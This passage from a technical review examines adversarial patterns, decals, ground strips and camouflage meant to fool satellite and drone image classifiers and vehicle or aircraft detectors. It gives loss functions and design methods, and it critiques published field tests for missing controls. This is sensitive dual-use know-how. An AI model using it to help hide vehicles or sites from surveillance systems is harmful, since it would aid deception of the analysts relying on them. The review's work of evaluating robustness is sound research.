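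As described, t_i rescaled the pattern but did not add haze, change the lighting or blur it. The pattern therefore kept the same colours in a hazy image as in a clear one. The experiment tests whether a pattern still works when its surroundings and scale change, but it leaves out most of the changes that would affect how the pattern on a real sheet looks.

### The Functional Map of the World experiment

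The images came from *Functional Map of the World* (2017), a public collection of more than a million satellite images labelled by what each site is used for. Czaja and colleagues used a subset of about 53,000 images of 12,000 sites. They required at least eight images of each site within the limits on viewing angle, cloud and sun height given in the previous section. The classifier also had to label every image correctly before the attack, which left only 66 sites.

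The researchers ran a white-box attack on CNN-I, a neural network first trained on everyday photographs and then adapted to satellite images. They chose four target labels in advance: crop field, hospital, office building and park. They placed a square pattern of 60, 80 or 100 elements a side in the centre of every image, and designed the pattern using either the first image of the site or the first four. Each design took about ten minutes on one graphics card.

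| Width of square | Images used for design | Chosen label | Any wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 1 | 11.9% | 38.1% |
| 40 m | 1 | 15.5% | 43.2% |
| 50 m | 1 | 19.2% | 50.8% |
| 30 m | 4 | 31.3% | 51.7% |
| 40 m | 4 | 44.5% | 61.5% |
| 50 m | 4 | 53.1% | 67.3% |

At first sight, designing on four passes nearly triples the success rate. However, Czaja and colleagues measured success "across the entire sequence" and gave no separate score for images that the design had not used. The scored images therefore appear to include the design images, which is like grading students partly on questions they have already practised. If a site has N images and the design used m of them, the overall success rate S is

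$$S = \frac{m}{N}\, s_{\text{design}} + \left(1 - \frac{m}{N}\right) s_{\text{new}}$$

If every site had exactly eight images and the 50 m square always worked on its four design images, those four would supply 50 of the 53.1 percentage points, and success on new images would be about 6%. The same calculation for the square designed on one image gives about 8%, so the extra design images would not have improved success on new passes. With twelve images per site, success on new images would be about 30% for the four-image design. If the square did no better on its design images than on the others, success on new images would be 53.1%.

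The 6% case is too pessimistic, because the patterns did not always work even on the images used to design them. Still, we can't tell from the published numbers how much four past images help an attacker on the fifth. A clean test would be to design the pattern on older images and score it only on later ones.

In the last column of the table, the 50 m square designed on one image caused errors in 50.8% of images, but only 19.2% received the chosen label. Some of the other errors may have come from covering the site. A 50 m square hides a quarter of a site 100 m across, and could hide a fountain or a helipad completely. Czaja and colleagues reported no control pattern, such as a square of random colours, so nobody can separate the effect of the design from the effect of covering the ground. The rate for the chosen label is better evidence of the design's effect, since a random square would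 seldom produce one particular label out of more than sixty.

Even that rate needs a baseline, because CNN-I was poor at recognising two of the four target labels. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed sites and false labels and is 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.39 for hospitals and 0.20 for office buildings in the original tests. If the classifier tends to label unfamiliar built-up scenes as office buildings, an arbitrary square might sometimes produce that label too.

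Success also depended on the size of the site. Patterns that occupied more pixels worked more often, and stadiums, shopping malls and amusement parks were among the hardest sites to disguise. Czaja and colleagues suggest that a pattern with fewer pixels limits what the attacker can change. This is consistent with the averaging described above, but patterns with more pixels also covered a larger share of the scene, and the experiment did not vary pixel count and coverage separately.

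### How far the result carries over to real passes

The test was digital, and no 50 m square was printed or photographed from orbit. The method also treats the whole scene as flat. In the place-of-worship example, the pattern covers both the building and the ground, so a real sheet would have to run up the walls. If the building were 10 m high, a view 27° off-nadir would shift the part on the roof by about 5 m relative to the part on the ground, which is the width of ten elements.

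Requiring the sun to be at least 60° above the horizon removes much of the seasonal variation from the test outside the tropics. At 50° north, the sun gets that high only around midday between late May and late July. Any qualifying site that far north would appear only in summer, without the snow, long shadows or bare winter fields that a permanent pattern would have to work in. The images span several years on average, so some change remains.

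The imperfect alignment of the images makes the test harder than real use in one respect, because a real sheet would stay in the same place on the ground between passes. Better alignment might therefore have raised the success rate, but haze, blur and a wider range of seasons would probably have lowered it.

Finally, all the results come from one classifier whose design dates from 2017. They show that a white-box attacker could find patterns that worked on that model in edited images, but they do not include a success rate for current models or for an attacker who has to guess which model the analyst uses.

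### Consistent and intermittent deception

An average success rate hides the difference between an error and a targeted success. Of the two helipad images in the previous section, CNN-I mistook only the first for an office building, which was not the label the attacker wanted. That image counted as an error but not as a targeted success, and the second counted as neither.

Deception is consistent if the model gives the wrong answer on every pass and intermittent if it does so on only some. A 53.1% success rate is compatible with either. The pattern might work on every pass at about half the sites and never at the rest, or it might work on about half the passes at every site. In the second case, if the passes were independent, the chance of success on all eight would be 0.531⁸, or about 0.6%. Czaja and colleagues did not report how many sites the pattern disguised on every pass, which an attacker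 trying to conceal a site for a year would need to know.

Intermittent deception is enough for some purposes. With lucky timing, it could trigger a false alert at a moment useful to the attacker or make an analyst discard one important image. For long-term concealment, it may be worse than doing nothing, because a site that appears to change from a helipad to an office building and back invites a closer look.

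The objective could be changed to favour consistency. Minimising the sum of the losses lets good passes make up for bad ones, at least in part. An attacker who needed every pass could instead minimise the largest loss among them:

$$\min_r \max_i\; J\big(t_i(x_i) \oplus t_i(r),\, \ell\big)$$

This would focus the design on whichever pass was currently hardest to fool. It would probably lower the average success rate somewhat, and the pattern could still fail on a pass unlike any in the design set.

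An attack's success also depends on how the analyst combines the passes. In its original form, CNN-I added up its scores for each label over all images of a site and chose the label with the highest total. This raised its average F1 score from 0.618 for single images to 0.678 for whole sequences. Czaja and colleagues counted errors image by image, so their figures don't measure how often the combined answer would have been wrong. When scores are summed, a pattern could cause errors by a narrow margin in five of eight images and still fail if the classifier labeled the other three correctly with high confidence. It could also succeed by causing very confident errors in only three.

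### Models that read several dates together

CNN-I looked at each image separately and added up the results afterwards. Other models take several dates as a single input and can use changes in a place over time. *Functional Map of the World* also tested such a model, LSTM-I, which reads a sequence in order and carries information from one image to the next. Its F1 score was 0.684, almost the same as CNN-I's. Czaja and colleagues gave this similarity as a reason for attacking only the simpler model. Starting with the simpler model is reasonable, but two models that are equally accurate on ordinary images can differ greatly in how easily a pattern fools them.

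Larger models of this kind have since become common. Prithvi is a family of general-purpose satellite image models that users adapt to tasks such as mapping crops. The first version accepts images from up to three dates at once, according to the comparison in *AlphaEarth Foundations* (2025). *Towards Scalable and Generalizable Earth Observation Data Mining via Foundation Model Composition* (2025) describes the second version, which appeared in December 2024. Its developers trained it on 4.2 million image series with 30 m pixels, and some variants also take in the date and location of each image.

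Against a model F that reads m dates together, the attacker's problem would become

$$\min_r J\big(F(z_1(r), \ldots, z_m(r)),\, \ell\big), \qquad z_i(r) = t_i(x_i) \oplus t_i(r)$$

The model now gives one answer for the whole series, so the pattern no longer has to succeed on each date. Small effects on several dates could add up, or a strong effect on one date could decide the result. But the model can also learn how land normally changes. A wheat field turns from bare soil to green to stubble over a season, so a painted sheet that looks much the same throughout could stand out.

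Coarse pixels would add to the difficulty. A 50 m square contains at most one whole 30 m pixel, so its 10,000 elements would blend into a few average colours. The attacker would do better to control how those colours change over time by planting, covering or clearing the ground on particular dates. The attacker would also have to guess which dates the user will choose. *AlphaEarth Foundations* limited cloud cover to 20% for most of its tests of Prithvi, and an attacker cannot know months ahead which passes will be that clear.

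There appears to be no published attack from 2025 or 2026, digital or physical, on a model that maps crops or land cover from a series of satellite images. *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), one of the newer attacks on satellite image models, adds computer-generated fog to single images and adjusts its shape until the classifier fails. An attacker could not produce fog in that shape on the ground.

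The closest work on a series of observations concerns weather. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) describes an attack on GenCast, a Google model that predicts the weather from the state of the atmosphere at two successive times. The attack program searched for small changes to both states that together produced a chosen forecast. It kept the changes to each quantity, such as temperature or wind, within the range of ordinary measurement noise and made them average out to zero. Altering less than 0.1% of the measurements could produce false forecasts of hurricanes and heat waves, or move the predicted path of Hurricane Katrina away from New Orleans. Even under ideal conditions for the defender, the detection methods tested caught fewer than 3.1% of the altered inputs.

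GenCast also starts each forecast from random noise, so the changes have to work despite that randomness, much as an EOT design has to work despite changes of view. But Imgrund and colleagues assumed an attacker who could tamper with the data and choose a different change for each time. Someone who lays a sheet on the ground has one design for all dates and controls only the pixels the sheet covers. The attack shows that using data from several times does not by itself make a model safe, but it gives little evidence on whether a fixed pattern could fool such a model.

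Controlling more dates seems to help an attacker who can edit the images. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) tests models that compare images from two dates. Average attack success was 85% to 90% when both images were altered and 53% to 73% when only one was. A sheet left in place would appear on both dates, but it would have to work with the same colours each time and while covering only a small part of the scene.

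## Patterns that hide vehicles and aircraft from detectors

A classifier gives a whole image one label, whereas an object detector has to find each car or aircraft and draw a box around it. To hide a car, an attacker has to lower the detector's confidence that the box contains an object. Printed patterns have lowered this confidence considerably in images taken from a drone and from a tall building. However, the main field test used no printed control pattern, so its results don't show how much of the drop came from the design and how much from covering part of the car.

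### How a detector scores an object

YOLOv3, a detector from 2018 that several of these studies attack, divides the image into coarse, medium and fine grids. For each grid cell, it predicts three boxes, each with an objectness score between 0 and 1. A 256-pixel-wide image yields 4,032 candidate boxes, most of which contain nothing and score close to zero. The software discards boxes that score below a threshold, often 0.5. When several remaining boxes overlap heavily, it keeps the one with the highest score.

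Each box's score depends on the image both inside and outside the box. A windscreen, a roof edge and the shadow beside a car can all raise it. Any opaque sheet can lower the score by covering some of these features. A pattern can also lower it by adding colours and shapes that count as evidence against a car, but these have to be designed. Shrestha and colleagues, whose printable roof decals the first section introduced, mapped which parts of an image supported the vehicle label. Their decals weakened the evidence underneath them without drawing the model's attention to themselves.

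A pattern can greatly lower a detector's confidence score for a car without hiding it. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector still draws a box around a car whose score drops from 0.90 to 0.55, but misses one whose score drops from 0.55 to 0.45.

### The loss for a printable patch

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, carried out one of the first field tests of such patterns from above. For each training image i, they pasted the patch P onto or around the cars, ran the detector and computed

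$$L_i(P) = \max(\tilde{S}_i) + \delta\,\mathrm{NPS}(P) + \gamma\,\mathrm{TV}(P)$$

The set S̃_i contains all the objectness scores in the image, and the loss uses only the highest. Each step of the design loop therefore targets the box with the highest score. Once that score falls below another box's, the loop targets that box instead.

The second term is the non-printability score,

$$\mathrm{NPS}(P) = \sum_{u,v} \min_{c \in C} \lVert p_{u,v} - c \rVert$$

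For the patch pixel at position (u, v), it finds the closest colour c in a set C of printable colours and adds the distance between the two. The third term, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P) = \sum \sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$$

Here a and b are the differences in value between a pixel and the next one along each of the patch's two directions. The sum runs over every pixel in the red, green and blue channels. Total variation is higher for a noisy patch than for a smooth one. Du and colleagues set δ to 0.01 and γ to 2.5.

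The smoothness term makes patterns easier to print, and it can also strengthen the attack. Woo and Lee, who used the same loss in 2026, varied γ for strips placed around a car and measured how far the scores fell in edited images. The average reduction was 33% with γ at zero. It was 81% at γ = 1 and 79% at γ = 2.5, but fell to 47% at γ = 40, where the strips were almost a single colour. Smoothing probably helps because the software shrinks the patch to the size of a car in the image, which averages away fine detail, and a smoother design has less of it to lose.

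### Du and colleagues' field test

Du and colleagues carried out a white-box attack on a YOLOv3 detector, which they had first trained on everyday photographs and then adapted with about 20,000 overhead images of cars. They took training images at two sites. They photographed a side street from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 m up, and a car park with roughly 400 spaces from a drone at 60 m.

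Du and colleagues designed two kinds of patch. One was the size of an A0 poster and went on the car's roof. The other consisted of three strips, each 3.2 m by 20 cm, which lay on the ground around three sides of the car. The strips leave the car unmarked, and a driver can park between them. Du and colleagues did not design strips for the car park because the cars there stood too close together.

They optimised the patches with a simple form of EOT, and one version also simulated snow, rain, fog, autumn leaves and changes in sunlight. They used patches of random colours as a control.

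They measured the results in three ways. The average objectness reduction rate (AORR) applies to digital tests, where software can score the same image with and without the patch. In simplified notation, for K cars with scores s_k before and s̃_k after,

$$\mathrm{AORR} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{s_k - \tilde{s}_k}{s_k}$$

In a physical test, the car, the camera and the light change a little between videos, so there are no matched pairs of images with and without the patch. The objectness score ratio (OSR) is therefore a car's average score in frames with the patch divided by its average score in separate frames without it. A ratio of 1 means the patch had no effect, and lower values mean a stronger attack.

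The normalised detection rate (NDR) is the share of frames in which the car scores above a threshold τ with the patch, divided by the share without it. If the detector finds the car in 45% of frames with the patch and 90% without it, the NDR is 0.5.

The OSR alone does not measure how often the detector missed the car. Suppose a bare car always scores 0.9. With an OSR of 0.5, the patched car could score a steady 0.45 and never be detected at a threshold of 0.5. Its score could also alternate between 0.9 and zero, so that the detector finds the car in half the frames. The NDR would distinguish these cases. Du and colleagues plot the NDR against the threshold only for roof patches, and the curves differ from car to car.

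### Digital results and the effect of covering a car

The table gives the AORR in edited images. "Weather test" means that Du and colleagues also added simulated weather to the test images.

| Site and patch | Test images | Designed without weather | Designed with weather | Random colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street, roof | Ordinary | 71.2% | 60.2% | 29.0% |
| Street, roof | Weather test | 61.5% | 55.8% | 30.3% |
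| Street, strips | Ordinary | 81.4% | not designed | 22.0% |
| Street, strips | Weather test | 70.6% | not designed | 29.1% |
| Car park, roof | Ordinary | 87.8% | 85.6% | 51.3% |
| Car park, roof | Weather test | 76.8% | 69.3% | 29.4% |

The random patterns alone lowered scores by 22% to 51%. On ordinary images, the patches designed without accounting for weather added another 37 to 59 percentage points to the reduction. The design clearly matters, but the 88% reduction for the car park overstates its effect, because an unoptimised patch produced more than half of that reduction.

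Woo and Lee repeated the digital part of the experiment for the street, using a similar detector and adding a third layout with strips on only two sides of the car. They reported mean average precision (mAP) as well as AORR. The mAP reflects how many real cars the detector finds and how well it ranks them above false detections, with 100% being perfect. Their detector scored 56.2% on unedited images.

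| Placement | AORR, designed without weather | AORR, designed with weather | mAP, random colours | mAP, designed without weather | mAP, designed with weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof | 72.6% | 53.8% | 20.0% | 6.0% | 4.1% |
| Strips on three sides | 85.5% | 79.4% | 27.3% | 7.5% | 4.9% |
| Strips on two sides | 67.4% | 66.5% | 39.7% | 10.9% | 5.5% |

Woo and Lee conclude that the optimised patterns caused most of the loss in performance, but their mAP figures support this only for the two-sided strips, where a random pattern lowered the mAP by 17 points and the design lowered it by another 29. A random roof patch lowered the mAP by 36 points, and the design without weather lowered it by only another 14. With strips on three sides, the random pattern accounted for 29 of the 49 points lost. Random patterns may have more effect on the roof because a sheet there hides much of what makes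 a car recognisable, while strips beside the car mostly leave it in view.

### Did simulated weather help?

Patches designed without simulated weather did better than patches designed with it in all four comparisons, even when the test images contained the same kinds of simulated weather. The patches designed with weather also looked dimmer. Du and colleagues had expected that adding weather would make the patches more robust, and they left explaining the result for future work.

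Woo and Lee reached the same conclusion from their AORR figures. They suggest that fog, rain and large changes in brightness favor different designs, so a pattern optimized for all of them is a weaker compromise. Their simulation covered a wide range of conditions. One of its seven equally likely options darkens the image by a random factor that can approach zero, and no patch can have much effect in a nearly black image. Another can as much as double the brightness. The gains in Yuan and Zhang's street-level tests also became inconsistent once the simulated range was wide enough.

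However, the mAP figures in Woo and Lee's table contradict their conclusion. The weather-trained patches gave a lower mAP, and thus a stronger attack, for all three placements, both with and without simulated weather in the test images. The differences in these six comparisons ranged from 0.7 to 5.3 points. Woo and Lee describe the two measures as consistent and do not comment on the reversal. By contrast, Du and colleagues' precision curves agreed with their AORR and favoured the patches trained without weather.

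Neither paper reports repeating the design from different random starting points, so some of these gaps could be chance. There was also no test in real weather. Du and colleagues printed only the patches designed without simulated weather and filmed them in sun and shade. Their result shows only that one rather crude weather simulation failed to improve the scores it was meant to improve, not that an attacker can ignore the weather.

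### Results with printed patches

For the physical test, Du and colleagues printed the patches on coated paper and put them on or around three cars (grey, white and blue). They filmed at 25 frames a second.

| Site | Car | Patch | Conditions | OSR | Score reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street | Grey | Roof | Moving, sun and shade | 0.343 | 66% |
| Street | Grey | Roof | Parked, sun | 0.251 | 75% |
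| Street | Grey | Roof | Parked, shade | 0.255 | 75% |
| Street | Grey | Strips | Parked, sun | 0.429 | 57% |
| Street | White | Roof | Moving, sun and shade | 0.286 | 71% |
| Street | White | Roof | Parked, sun | 0.285 | 72% |
| Street | White | Roof | Parked, shade | 0.197 | 80% |
| Street | White | Strips | Parked, sun | 0.748 | 25% |
| Car park | Grey | Roof | Parked, sun | 0.509 | 49% |
| Car park | Blue | Roof | Parked, shade | 0.208 | 79% |
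| Car park | White | Roof | Parked, sun | 0.746 | 25% |

The ratios range from 0.197 to 0.748, or reductions of 25% to 80%. The paper's text gives the range as 25% to 85%, but nothing in the table supports the 85% figure.

In the street, the printed roof patches worked about as well as they had in the digital test. The average reduction was 71% in the digital test, and the six measurements with real cars ranged from 66% to 80%. The strips were the stronger design in the digital test, at 81%, but achieved only 57% and 25% outdoors. In the car park, the reduction from the roof patches fell from 88% in the digital test to 49% and 25% on the two cars in the sun.

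Woo and Lee plausibly attribute the difference between roof patches and ground strips to alignment. A roof patch stays aligned with the car as it moves, while strips work only if they lie in the right position relative to the car. But the evidence on printed strips is two measurements, both in sunlight with the car parked, and nobody varied the position of the strips to test the idea.

The same white car had a ratio of 0.285 in the sunny street and 0.746 in the sunny car park. The patch design, camera, height and background all differed between the two sites, so the effect of each can't be separated. The blue car had the best result in the car park, but it was also the only car in the shade, and the detector's initial confidence in it was lower.

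The detector gives most of the unpatched cars in Du and colleagues' examples a score above 0.9. If 0.9 was typical, roof patches lowered the average score in the street to between 0.18 and 0.31, well below the usual threshold. The white car in the car park would still have averaged about 0.67, so the detector would probably have found it in most frames.

The biggest gap in the experiment is the lack of a control with printed random patterns, which Du and colleagues tested only in edited images. Every ratio in the table therefore compares a patched car with a bare one. In the digital test, random colours on the roofs of cars in the car park lowered scores by 51%, roughly equivalent to an OSR of 0.49. The two sunlit cars in the car park, at 0.509 and 0.746, did no better than that. The white car with strips, at 0.748, did only slightly better than the 0.78 expected from random strips. The roof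 patches in the street did far better than the 0.71 expected from random colours, and they are the paper's strongest evidence that the design itself worked outdoors. These comparisons are rough because the two measures average scores differently and a printed random pattern might behave differently from a pasted one.

The sample is also small. The street videos contain 4,699 frames with patches (about three minutes) and 526 without (about 21 seconds). Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the videos are weak evidence of how the patches would perform on another day or on other cars.

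### One field test in two papers

Woo and Lee (June 2026) set out to study how well digital patches transfer to the physical world, and they describe printing patches and filming cars at the same two heights. But their table of physical results cites Du and colleagues. All eleven ratios are identical to those of Du and colleagues, and the frame totals of 5,225 and 2,126 match the sums of their frame counts. Only the digital results are new. The finding that roof patches beat strips outdoors therefore comes from Du and colleagues' 2021 experiment alone.

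This has affected how Shrestha and colleagues read the evidence. They cite Du and colleagues for the claim that the attack transfers to the physical world, and Woo and Lee for a large gap between digital and physical effectiveness. They treat Woo and Lee's paper as support for their own negative result, although both claims come from the same videos. The videos partly support both claims, because roof patches in the street transferred well and the other patches mostly did not.

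### Printed decals in 2026

Shrestha and colleagues' September 2026 study is better controlled. They compared every result with that of a control decal of the same size, and they repeated the main designs from three random starting points. They tested these designs on four detectors and several segmentation models, which label every pixel of an image instead of drawing boxes.

The designed decals raised the attack success rate on the detectors by at most 2.6 percentage points over the control, including on the detector used to design them. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that most of the raw success on detectors came from having any object on the vehicle. The decals' gain over the control was larger on segmentation models, reaching 12 percentage points on one.

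They also measured which colours their printer could produce by printing and scanning a chart of 216 samples. Decals restricted to those colours did better against three of six segmentation models and worse against two of the four detectors. In further tests, the choice of hues made a large difference, but the number of colours and their strength did not explain the mixed results.

Photographs of the printed decals showed no sign that the attack had transferred from simulation. However, the test was too small to distinguish a decal that worked as predicted from one that did nothing. The data put an upper limit of 13.3% on the success rate, which is above the 12.1% predicted by the simulation.

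These results are hard to compare directly with Du and colleagues' large score reductions, because a car's score can fall by half while the detector still finds the car, and only a missed car would count as a success. Still, Shrestha and colleagues' small margin over the control is a good reason to distrust any detection result that compares a patched vehicle only with a bare one.

### Patterned ground under an unmarked aircraft

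Because detectors rely on an object's surroundings, an attacker can also leave the object alone and cover the ground around it with a pattern. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CBA*, call this a Contextual Background Attack. They photographed a model aircraft on a black background, extracted its outline and optimised only the pixels outside it, so that the aircraft stands on the pattern.

During the design, the researchers pasted the whole composite, the pattern with a model aircraft on it, beside each real aircraft in the training images. They did not paste the pattern under the real aircraft because the outlines differed too much. The loss was the average objectness of everything the detector found plus 1.5 times the total variation. Because the average covered every detection, the pattern had to hide both the model aircraft on it and the real one beside it.

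The physical test used 18 aircraft models at 1:400 scale and 20 detectors. Lian and colleagues averaged each detector's confidence over the aircraft, counting any value below 0.2 as zero. They compared their pattern with patches from an earlier method, placed either on the aircraft or beside them. The table shows each pattern's results on the detector its designers used.

| Detector | No pattern | Patch on aircraft | Patch beside aircraft | Patterned ground |
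|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 0.996 | 0.246 | 0.929 | 0.000 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.996 | 0.503 | 0.968 | 0.264 |
| YOLOv5n | 0.816 | 0.704 | 0.764 | 0.000 |
| VarifocalNet | 0.921 | 0.701 | 0.847 | 0.438 |

Ten of the detectors missed every aircraft on the patterned ground. Patches beside the aircraft had little effect on any of these four detectors, which fits the poor results of Du and colleagues' printed strips. The columns differ in design method as well as placement. Lian and colleagues tested whether size and position alone explained the result by giving the earlier patches the same size and position as their own pattern, and those patches barely changed the detections. This is a more useful control than a bare aircraft, though a random pattern would have been better.

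The patterns also transferred between detectors, but unevenly. A pattern designed on YOLOv5n made seven other detectors miss all 18 aircraft. Lian and colleagues write that every average confidence in this test was below 0.208, but their full results show 0.391 for the closely related YOLOv5m. A pattern designed on YOLOv2, an older and weaker detector, hardly transferred to some models. YOLOv3's average confidence, for example, was still 0.879. Lian and colleagues suggest that a weak model provides too little information for designing an effective pattern. An attacker who doesn't know the real detector would therefore need to choose the substitute carefully.

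The attack looked much weaker in the digital test than in the physical one. YOLOv5n kept about half of its average precision on the edited images but missed every model aircraft on the printed pattern. This does not show that printing improved the attack, because the pattern lay beside the aircraft in the digital test and under them in the physical test.

Scale is the main obstacle to applying the result outdoors. At 1:400, a 40 m airliner is a 10 cm toy, and an office laser printer can print the ground pattern beneath it. At full size, the pattern would cover roughly 40 by 40 m of concrete. A photograph of a table-top scene also lacks the haze, blur and coarse pixels of a satellite image. The pattern would also stay in place when the aircraft left, so an analyst would know where to look for it later.

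### Smaller patches and whole-vehicle camouflage

Some newer designs try to reduce the area an attacker has to cover. *Spatially Adaptive and Distillation-Enhanced Mini-Patch Attacks for Remote Sensing Image Object Detection* (2025) replaces one large patch on an aircraft with several small ones. The method combines a map of the detector's normal attention with a map of where small changes affect the detector most, and places the patches where the combined values are highest. It first optimises larger patches there, then trains the small ones to imitate their effect. In a digital test on RSOD, a public collection of overhead images, three small patches hid aircraft from YOLOv5n with a reported success rate of 88.3%. Small patches would lose their detail sooner than large ones as image resolution fell.

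Other researchers change the appearance of the whole vehicle. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses an image generator to repaint vehicles in real photographs, including a set taken from directly above. In one version, the vehicle takes on the look of the ground around it. This suits a parked vehicle, but one that moves would need repainting at each new location. In the other version, the vehicle takes on the look of something common in that type of scene, so one paint scheme can work in many places.

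The generator first learns to change a vehicle's style while keeping its shape, then trains against a detector, with extra penalties to keep the colours natural. The camouflage lowered the detectors' average precision by more than 38%, and people judged it less conspicuous than earlier designs. Fang and colleagues also report that the camouflage works on detectors they had not trained against, and call its transfer to the physical world promising.

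Two features of the method would limit its effectiveness against satellites. It produces an edited photograph from one viewpoint, so a painter would still have to work out the sides the photograph does not show. It also keeps the lightness of each part of the vehicle close to the original to preserve the shape. A commercial satellite's sharpest band records only brightness, so much of the disguise might not appear in it.

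*Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) presents a texture for a complete 3D car. The researchers designed it against YOLOv3 and tested it on other detectors to see how well it transferred. In a driving simulator, they viewed the car from eight camera elevations and every 2° around it, for a total of 1,440 views. They also printed the patterns on 1:24 model cars and photographed them from various angles and distances. The highest simulated camera was 60° above the horizon, or 30° off nadir. Many satellite images are taken closer to straight down, where the roof and bonnet fill most of the view and the painted sides disappear.

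### Dazzle-painted trucks

In late May and early June 2026, photographs of Russian military trucks with bold white patterns appeared on social media. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes two designs on Ural and KAMAZ trucks, one with zebra-like stripes and the other with swirling leaf shapes. Both designs extend over the wheels and resemble the dazzle paint that the British navy introduced in 1917 to make it harder for submarine crews to judge a ship's range and course.

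The apparent target is the software on Ukrainian drones, which search for trucks at much closer range than a satellite. Todd Humphreys, a navigation researcher at the University of Texas, explains in RNL's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that the paint pushes a truck "out of distribution", meaning that it no longer resembles the images the model learned from. Unlike with the attacks above, nobody has shown that the painters optimised the stripes against any detector. The stripes may work more like a control pattern. Du and colleagues' random colours lowered scores by 22% to 51% in edited images, so vivid paint could plausibly lower a drone's confidence too, though the score may not fall below the drone's threshold.

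A photograph of a painted truck does not show whether the paint hides it from a detector. No public trial compares painted and unpainted trucks, and Newdick says the effect remains to be seen. RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) adds that the effect depends on the quality of the sensors and algorithms and on whether the drone also carries a thermal camera. White paint over green may do little to hide a warm engine.

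Even if the paint works at first, it may not work for long. Humphreys expects any particular design to work only briefly, since developers can retrain the model on thousands of images of painted trucks. Chapple reports in *Zebra Trucks* that AI experts hold the same view. Newdick says developers could also train drones to look for the stripes, because nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. The paint also makes the trucks easier for a human operator to see.

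## Pattern size, image resolution and failed field tests

Printed patches have lowered a detector's scores in images taken from 40 to 60 m up. Each pixel in a satellite image covers much more ground, so the same patches would fill only a few pixels. In a trial in the Mojave Desert, printed patches failed even in images from a low-flying drone, although their design explains much of the failure.

### How many pixels a marking covers

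At a GSD of g metres, a square patch that spans N pixels must be Ng metres wide and so covers (Ng)² square metres. The table compares a GSD of 0.3 m, close to that of the sharpest commercial images, with Sentinel-2's 10 m. The first two rows describe the sheets from Du and colleagues' field test.

| Marking | At 0.3 m GSD | At 10 m GSD |
|---|---|---|
| Roof sheet, 1.19 by 0.84 m | 4.0 by 2.8 pixels | 0.12 by 0.08 pixels |
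| Ground strip, 3.2 by 0.2 m | 10.7 by 0.7 pixels | 0.32 by 0.02 pixels |
| Patch 160 pixels wide | 48 m wide, 2,304 m² | 1.6 km wide, 2.56 km² |
| Patch 320 pixels wide | 96 m wide, 9,216 m² | 3.2 km wide, 10.24 km² |

At 0.3 m resolution, the roof sheet has an area of about 11 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, the attacker controls roughly 33 numbers, compared with 76,800 in a 160 × 160-pixel patch. The strip is narrower than a pixel, so every pixel it touches mixes the strip's colour with the road's.

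At 10 m resolution, the roof sheet fills 1% of one pixel. Replacing a perfectly black sheet with a perfectly white one would change that pixel's reflectance by 0.01. This is less than the error of 0.015 that Sentinel-2's accuracy goal for atmospheric correction allows for ground that reflects 20% of the light. An attacker has to alter whole fields to fool a 10 m sensor.

Shrestha and colleagues measured in simulation how a pattern's size in the image affects the attack. They tested a 2 m roof decal on a segmentation model they had designed it to fool, with the camera pointing almost straight down. The attack succeeded in 69.1% of views from 19 to 30 m up, 18.2% from 30 to 40 m, 6.7% from 40 to 50 m and 3.6% from 50 to 63 m. Given the camera's geometry, the decal spanned about 47 to 75 pixels in the lowest band and 23 to 28 in the highest. At a GSD of 0.3 m, it would span about seven pixels.

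An ordinary decal of the same size had almost no effect at any height, so the decline reflects the adversarial design becoming less effective. The researchers had also filtered out detail too fine to survive at about 40 m, so the decal was not made only for low flights. But each height band contains only 55 to 68 usable views of three vehicles, and the exact percentages could easily change with more vehicles.

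Their photographs of printed decals on die-cast vehicles support the same conclusion. Shrinking a vehicle and its distance from the camera by the same factor leaves its size in pixels unchanged, so a toy can stand in for a car seen from a drone. The attack succeeded in none of the 21 pairs of photographs within the simulated height range. Its only success came at the closest camera position, equivalent to a height below that range. Shrestha and colleagues warn against applying the result to full-size vehicles outdoors, because a test with toys does not reproduce the surface finish, the atmosphere or the motion of an aircraft.

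### The Mojave Desert trial

*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a full-size trial. The team came from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, and CSET, a Georgetown University centre that studies security and technology.

They attacked four versions of Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions of an image and then labels them. One had been trained only on everyday photographs. They trained the other three further on overhead images: satellite images with a GSD of 30 cm from the xView collection, aerial images of cars with a GSD of 15 cm from the COWC collection, and drone photographs of a Humvee in the California desert.

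For each model, the researchers designed two patches, one 160 pixels wide and one 320 pixels wide. They repeatedly adjusted each patch to raise the detector's total loss, which combines errors in labelling objects, deciding whether an object is present, and placing boxes. A patch could therefore succeed by hiding real objects or by creating false detections.

The table shows mAP followed by mean average recall, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Recall is the share of real objects the detector finds. Both figures are averages over several thresholds for how closely a predicted box must match the true one. The model trained only on everyday photographs scored an mAP of 0.00 even without a patch, so it is not in the table.

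| Patch inserted by software | Satellite model | Aerial car model | Humvee model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 / 0.12 | 0.45 / 0.62 | 0.71 / 0.77 |
| Random, 160 pixels | 0.04 / 0.11 | 0.40 / 0.56 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| Designed, 160 pixels | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.19 / 0.49 | 0.14 / 0.74 |
| Random, 320 pixels | 0.03 / 0.07 | 0.27 / 0.38 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| Designed, 320 pixels | 0.02 / 0.03 | 0.00 / 0.01 | 0.02 / 0.73 |

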